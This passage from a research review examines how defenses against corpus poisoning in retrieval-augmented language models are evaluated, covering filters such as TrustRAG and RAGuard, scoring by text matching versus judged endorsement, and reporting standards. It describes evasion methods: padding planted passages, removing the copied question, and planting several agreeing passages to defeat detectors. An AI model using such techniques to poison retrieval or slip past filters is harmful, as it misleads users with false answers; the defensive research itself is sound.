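The contradiction test did worst, removing about half the honest passages while keeping nearly all the planted ones. The test keeps the largest set of passages that don't contradict each other, and five planted passages that agree can easily form that set.

ReliabilityRAG's proof requires an honest majority, and about half the passages here were planted, so the result doesn't refute it. Kumar and Sahaym's version also seems to compare the passages themselves instead of a model's short answers, so it could wrongly flag honest passages on different subjects.

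### Passage length and the choice of threshold

Filters can also detect planted passages by their length rather than their content. In a corpus of medical abstracts, Kumar and Sahaym's planted passages were so short that word count alone separated them perfectly from the genuine ones. To test whether the filters relied on length, Kumar and Sahaym padded the planted passages to a normal length with shuffled words, which added no readable content.

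TrustRAG's clustering stage missed none of the short planted passages but 83% of the padded ones, probably because the padding made them less alike. A classifier that Kumar and Sahaym trained themselves went from missing none to missing 99%, and 94% of all the planted passages then reached the model.

When the planted passages were padded with genuine prose, the perplexity filter missed 36% of them and RAGuard (Cheng et al.) missed 52%. Both caught every passage when the padding was shuffled words, because shuffled words are improbable text. Kumar and Sahaym had presented the perplexity filter's failure as a main result, but withdrew that claim after this check showed that length wasn't the cause.

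Their classifier missed 99% of the passages padded with shuffled words because its threshold no longer separated them from honest ones, but its AUROC on them was still 0.953. Suppose planted passages usually score 0.9, honest ones score 0.1, and the filter removes anything above 0.5. If padding lowers the planted scores to 0.3, they still rank above the honest ones, so the AUROC hardly changes, but every planted passage gets through.

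A new threshold can partly fix this kind of failure. At a threshold that removed 5% of honest passages, the same classifier would have missed 32% of the padded passages instead of 99%. Padding the passages and also removing the copied question lowered the AUROC to about 0.5, where no threshold could help. That combination also weakened the attack, because only 18% of the planted passages were still retrieved.

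The classifier relied on different cues in different corpora. In the medical corpus, removing the copied question barely affected it, while padding defeated it. In a corpus of financial documents, removing the question raised its miss rate by 42 points, while padding raised it by 1. A researcher who tried only one of these changes could easily conclude that the classifier was robust.

### What 21 evaluations reported

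Kumar and Sahaym checked 21 published evaluations of defenses, including many discussed in earlier sections. In eight, including RAG Security Bench, they confirmed that the planted passages contained the target question. In five others, the passages didn't contain the question but had another cue, such as repeated text or unusual length. In two, the passages had neither, and the published material on the remaining six was too incomplete to tell.

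Twelve of the 21 papers did not report a false-positive rate at the threshold they used, so readers can't tell whether a filter singled out planted passages or removed a large share of all passages.

Only three evaluations included a test without the copied question, and one of those, TrustRAG's, is unclear because its paper describes passages without the question as the default, but the released code always adds it. TrustRAG's published results may therefore come from a test that was easier for its filter than the paper suggests.

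Kumar and Sahaym's own study is small. Each result comes from 40 test questions per corpus, and the corpora hold 21,000 to 34,000 documents instead of the usual millions. They used one retriever and no reranker, and set most thresholds from no more than 200 genuine passages. In three of the four corpora, including the medical one, they generated the planted passages from templates, which probably made them easier to detect. They also hoped to predict from the cues alone where a filter would fail, but the prediction was in the wrong direction for 40 of 90 combinations of corpus, attack and filter. The most reliable finding is the drop for RAGuard (Cheng et al.), since it comes from the attack's original text with only the question removed, although that test used a rebuilt version of the filter.

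They make no claim for their own classifier as a defense. An attacker who adapted to it got 98% of planted passages past it.

### Attacks prevented and attacks introduced

Kumar and Sahaym mostly measured which passages a filter removed. Dahal and Xiong looked at how the answers changed. They collected four replies to each question, keeping the model, the target answer and the other settings the same:

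- clean corpus, no defense
- clean corpus, with the defense
- poisoned corpus, no defense
- poisoned corpus, with the defense

They used Llama-3-8B, five retrieved passages and 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. At first they counted an attack as successful if the target answer appeared anywhere in the reply. By that measure, 60 attacks succeeded on HotpotQA with one planted passage and no defense, and 60 succeeded with TrustRAG.

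With TrustRAG, the target answer disappeared from 20 replies and appeared in 20 others. These changes cancel out, so the totals alone make it look as if TrustRAG had no effect. Reporting only the 20 prevented cases would be just as misleading, because it would credit TrustRAG with stopping a third of the attacks.

Some apparent successes would have happened without the attack. With a clean corpus and no defense, 17 of the 100 HotpotQA replies contained the target answer. With one planted passage, only 46 of the 60 apparent successes came from questions whose clean reply lacked the target answer.

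One might correct for this by subtracting the clean rate from the rate under attack. The defense's effect would then be

Γ = (p₀ − c₀) − (p₁ − c₁)

where p and c are the rates with the poisoned and clean corpus, and 0 and 1 mean without and with the defense. For TrustRAG, this gives (60 − 17) − (60 − 29) = 12, which looks like an improvement of 12 points. But the rate under attack didn't change. The whole gain comes from the target answer appearing more often in clean replies, 29 times instead of 17. Dahal and Xiong therefore advise readers to look at the underlying rates along with the difference.

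### Mentioning an answer and endorsing it

Text matching counts any reply that contains the false answer as a successful attack, even one such as "One source says John Williams, but that seems unreliable." Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of replies in which TrustRAG had changed the result. They found that TrustRAG had actually prevented 16 of the 20 attacks scored as prevented, but had actually introduced only 6 of the 20 scored as introduced. In the other 14, the reply mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it.

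They then had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each reply endorsed the target answer. The table shows the number of successes in 100, first by text matching and then by judged endorsement. The last row gives the results for a prompt that tells the model to be careful with unreliable evidence.

| | HotpotQA, 1 planted | HotpotQA, 5 planted | Natural Questions, 1 planted | Natural Questions, 5 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
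| No defense | 60 / 35 | 96 / 77 | 64 / 42 | 92 / 59 |
| RobustRAG keywords (adapted) | 60 / 34 | 91 / 58 | 42 / 20 | 82 / 47 |
| TrustRAG (adapted) | 60 / 11 | 32 / 9 | 46 / 7 | 14 / 2 |
| Warning in the prompt | 72 / 61 | 94 / 76 | 70 / 55 | 92 / 65 |

TrustRAG had no effect on HotpotQA with one planted passage when attacks were scored by text matching, but it cut the number of successful attacks by more than two thirds when they were scored by judged endorsement. On Natural Questions, also with one planted passage, keyword aggregation did slightly better than TrustRAG by text matching but much worse by endorsement.

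TrustRAG's replies help explain the gap. They were often long explanations (a median of about 170 words on clean questions), and a reply that discusses conflicting sources is likely to name the false answer.

With one planted passage, the warning in the prompt made results worse by either measure. Judged endorsements rose from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. Dahal and Xiong don't explain the rise, but it is a good reason to test a cautionary prompt before relying on it.

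Dahal and Xiong compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 100 replies, chosen to include many difficult ones. The judge agreed with the human label in 64 of the 69 cases where it gave a clear yes or no about endorsement, but it gave an uncertain verdict on another 26. The endorsement counts in the table leave out uncertain verdicts, so the true numbers may be somewhat higher.

The judge had more trouble deciding whether TrustRAG's answers were correct. On 200 clean HotpotQA questions, it marked 29 answers as correct and was uncertain about 147, so TrustRAG's accuracy could be anywhere from about 15% to 88%. Dahal and Xiong conclude that they can't say whether TrustRAG keeps its answers useful, which is why the accuracy figures from RAG Security Bench matter. They also tested adapted versions of TrustRAG and RobustRAG, not exact copies.

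### From one planted passage to five

The number of planted passages also matters for Dahal and Xiong's detectors, which block an answer if the retrieved set looks unusual. The detector based on the gap between retrieval scores caught 59 of the 60 successful HotpotQA attacks that used one planted passage, but none of the 96 that used five.

A lone planted passage tends to score far above the honest ones, but when all five passages are planted, they all score high and the gap disappears. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.46, so a badly placed threshold can't be the only problem. Even with thresholds set to block about 20% of clean questions, none of the six detectors tested caught more than 4 of the 96 attacks.

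The same thing happened with Mistral-7B, where the score-gap detector caught 78 of 80 successful attacks with one planted passage and none of 100 with five. On Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B, it caught only 32 of 64 with one passage and 1 of 92 with five. Clustering filters do the opposite, working better against several planted passages than against one. An attacker can choose how many passages to plant, and a test with one number reveals little about how a defense performs with others.

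### What a convincing test would report

Kumar and Sahaym want researchers to publish how often planted passages contain the target question and how their length compares with that of honest passages. These figures should describe the passages as the attack inserts them. PoisonedRAG's archive stores them without the question, so two teams can both use "the PoisonedRAG passages" and run quite different tests. Researchers should then repeat the test after removing at least two such cues, and check that the altered passages are still retrieved and still make the false claim. Otherwise the test may penalize a filter for missing a passage that was no longer a threat.

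Tests of filters should report the miss rate and false-positive rate at the threshold an operator would use. Comparisons between filters should hold the false-positive rate equal. A filter that misses no planted passages but removes more than half of the honest ones should not count as a detector.

Dahal and Xiong's requirements concern the answers. A report should give the attacks prevented, the attacks introduced, the effect on clean questions, and whether each reply endorsed the false answer or only mentioned it. It should put uncertain judgments and refusals in separate columns. Dahal and Xiong's results with one and five planted passages also strongly support testing with several different numbers of passages.

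Researchers should also say exactly what counts as a successful attack. Liu and colleagues reviewed 118 papers and found that 61 used attack success or similar measures. Depending on the paper, a low success rate could mean that a defense had blocked a hidden instruction or stopped someone from extracting personal data.

Most tests also need more questions, or at least a statement of their uncertainty. Dahal and Xiong estimated by text matching that TrustRAG had no net effect on HotpotQA, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 12 points worse to 13 points better. With 100 questions, differences of a few points between defenses mean little. Liu and colleagues raised serious concerns about missing uncertainty estimates in 61% of the papers. RAG Security Bench averaged five runs and didn't report the variation between runs because it was small, but repeated runs on the same 100 questions don't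 show how results would change with other questions.

Tests should also include an attacker who knows the defense. Liu and colleagues were satisfied with this part of the evaluation in 48 of the 118 papers (41%), and in 51% of the 47 papers on poisoning, prompt injection and tracing answers to their sources. These results are more favorable than those of the earlier survey, which found that few RAG defenses had been tested against such an attacker, but the two surveys cover different papers and may have set different standards.

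Finally, publishing the full replies lets other people check the scoring. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's software saved only the first line of each reply from keyword aggregation. On HotpotQA, this made the defense look much more effective than it was. The target answer appeared in 23 of 100 saved replies with one planted passage and 26 with five. When they recovered the complete replies from their logs, the counts were 60 and 91.
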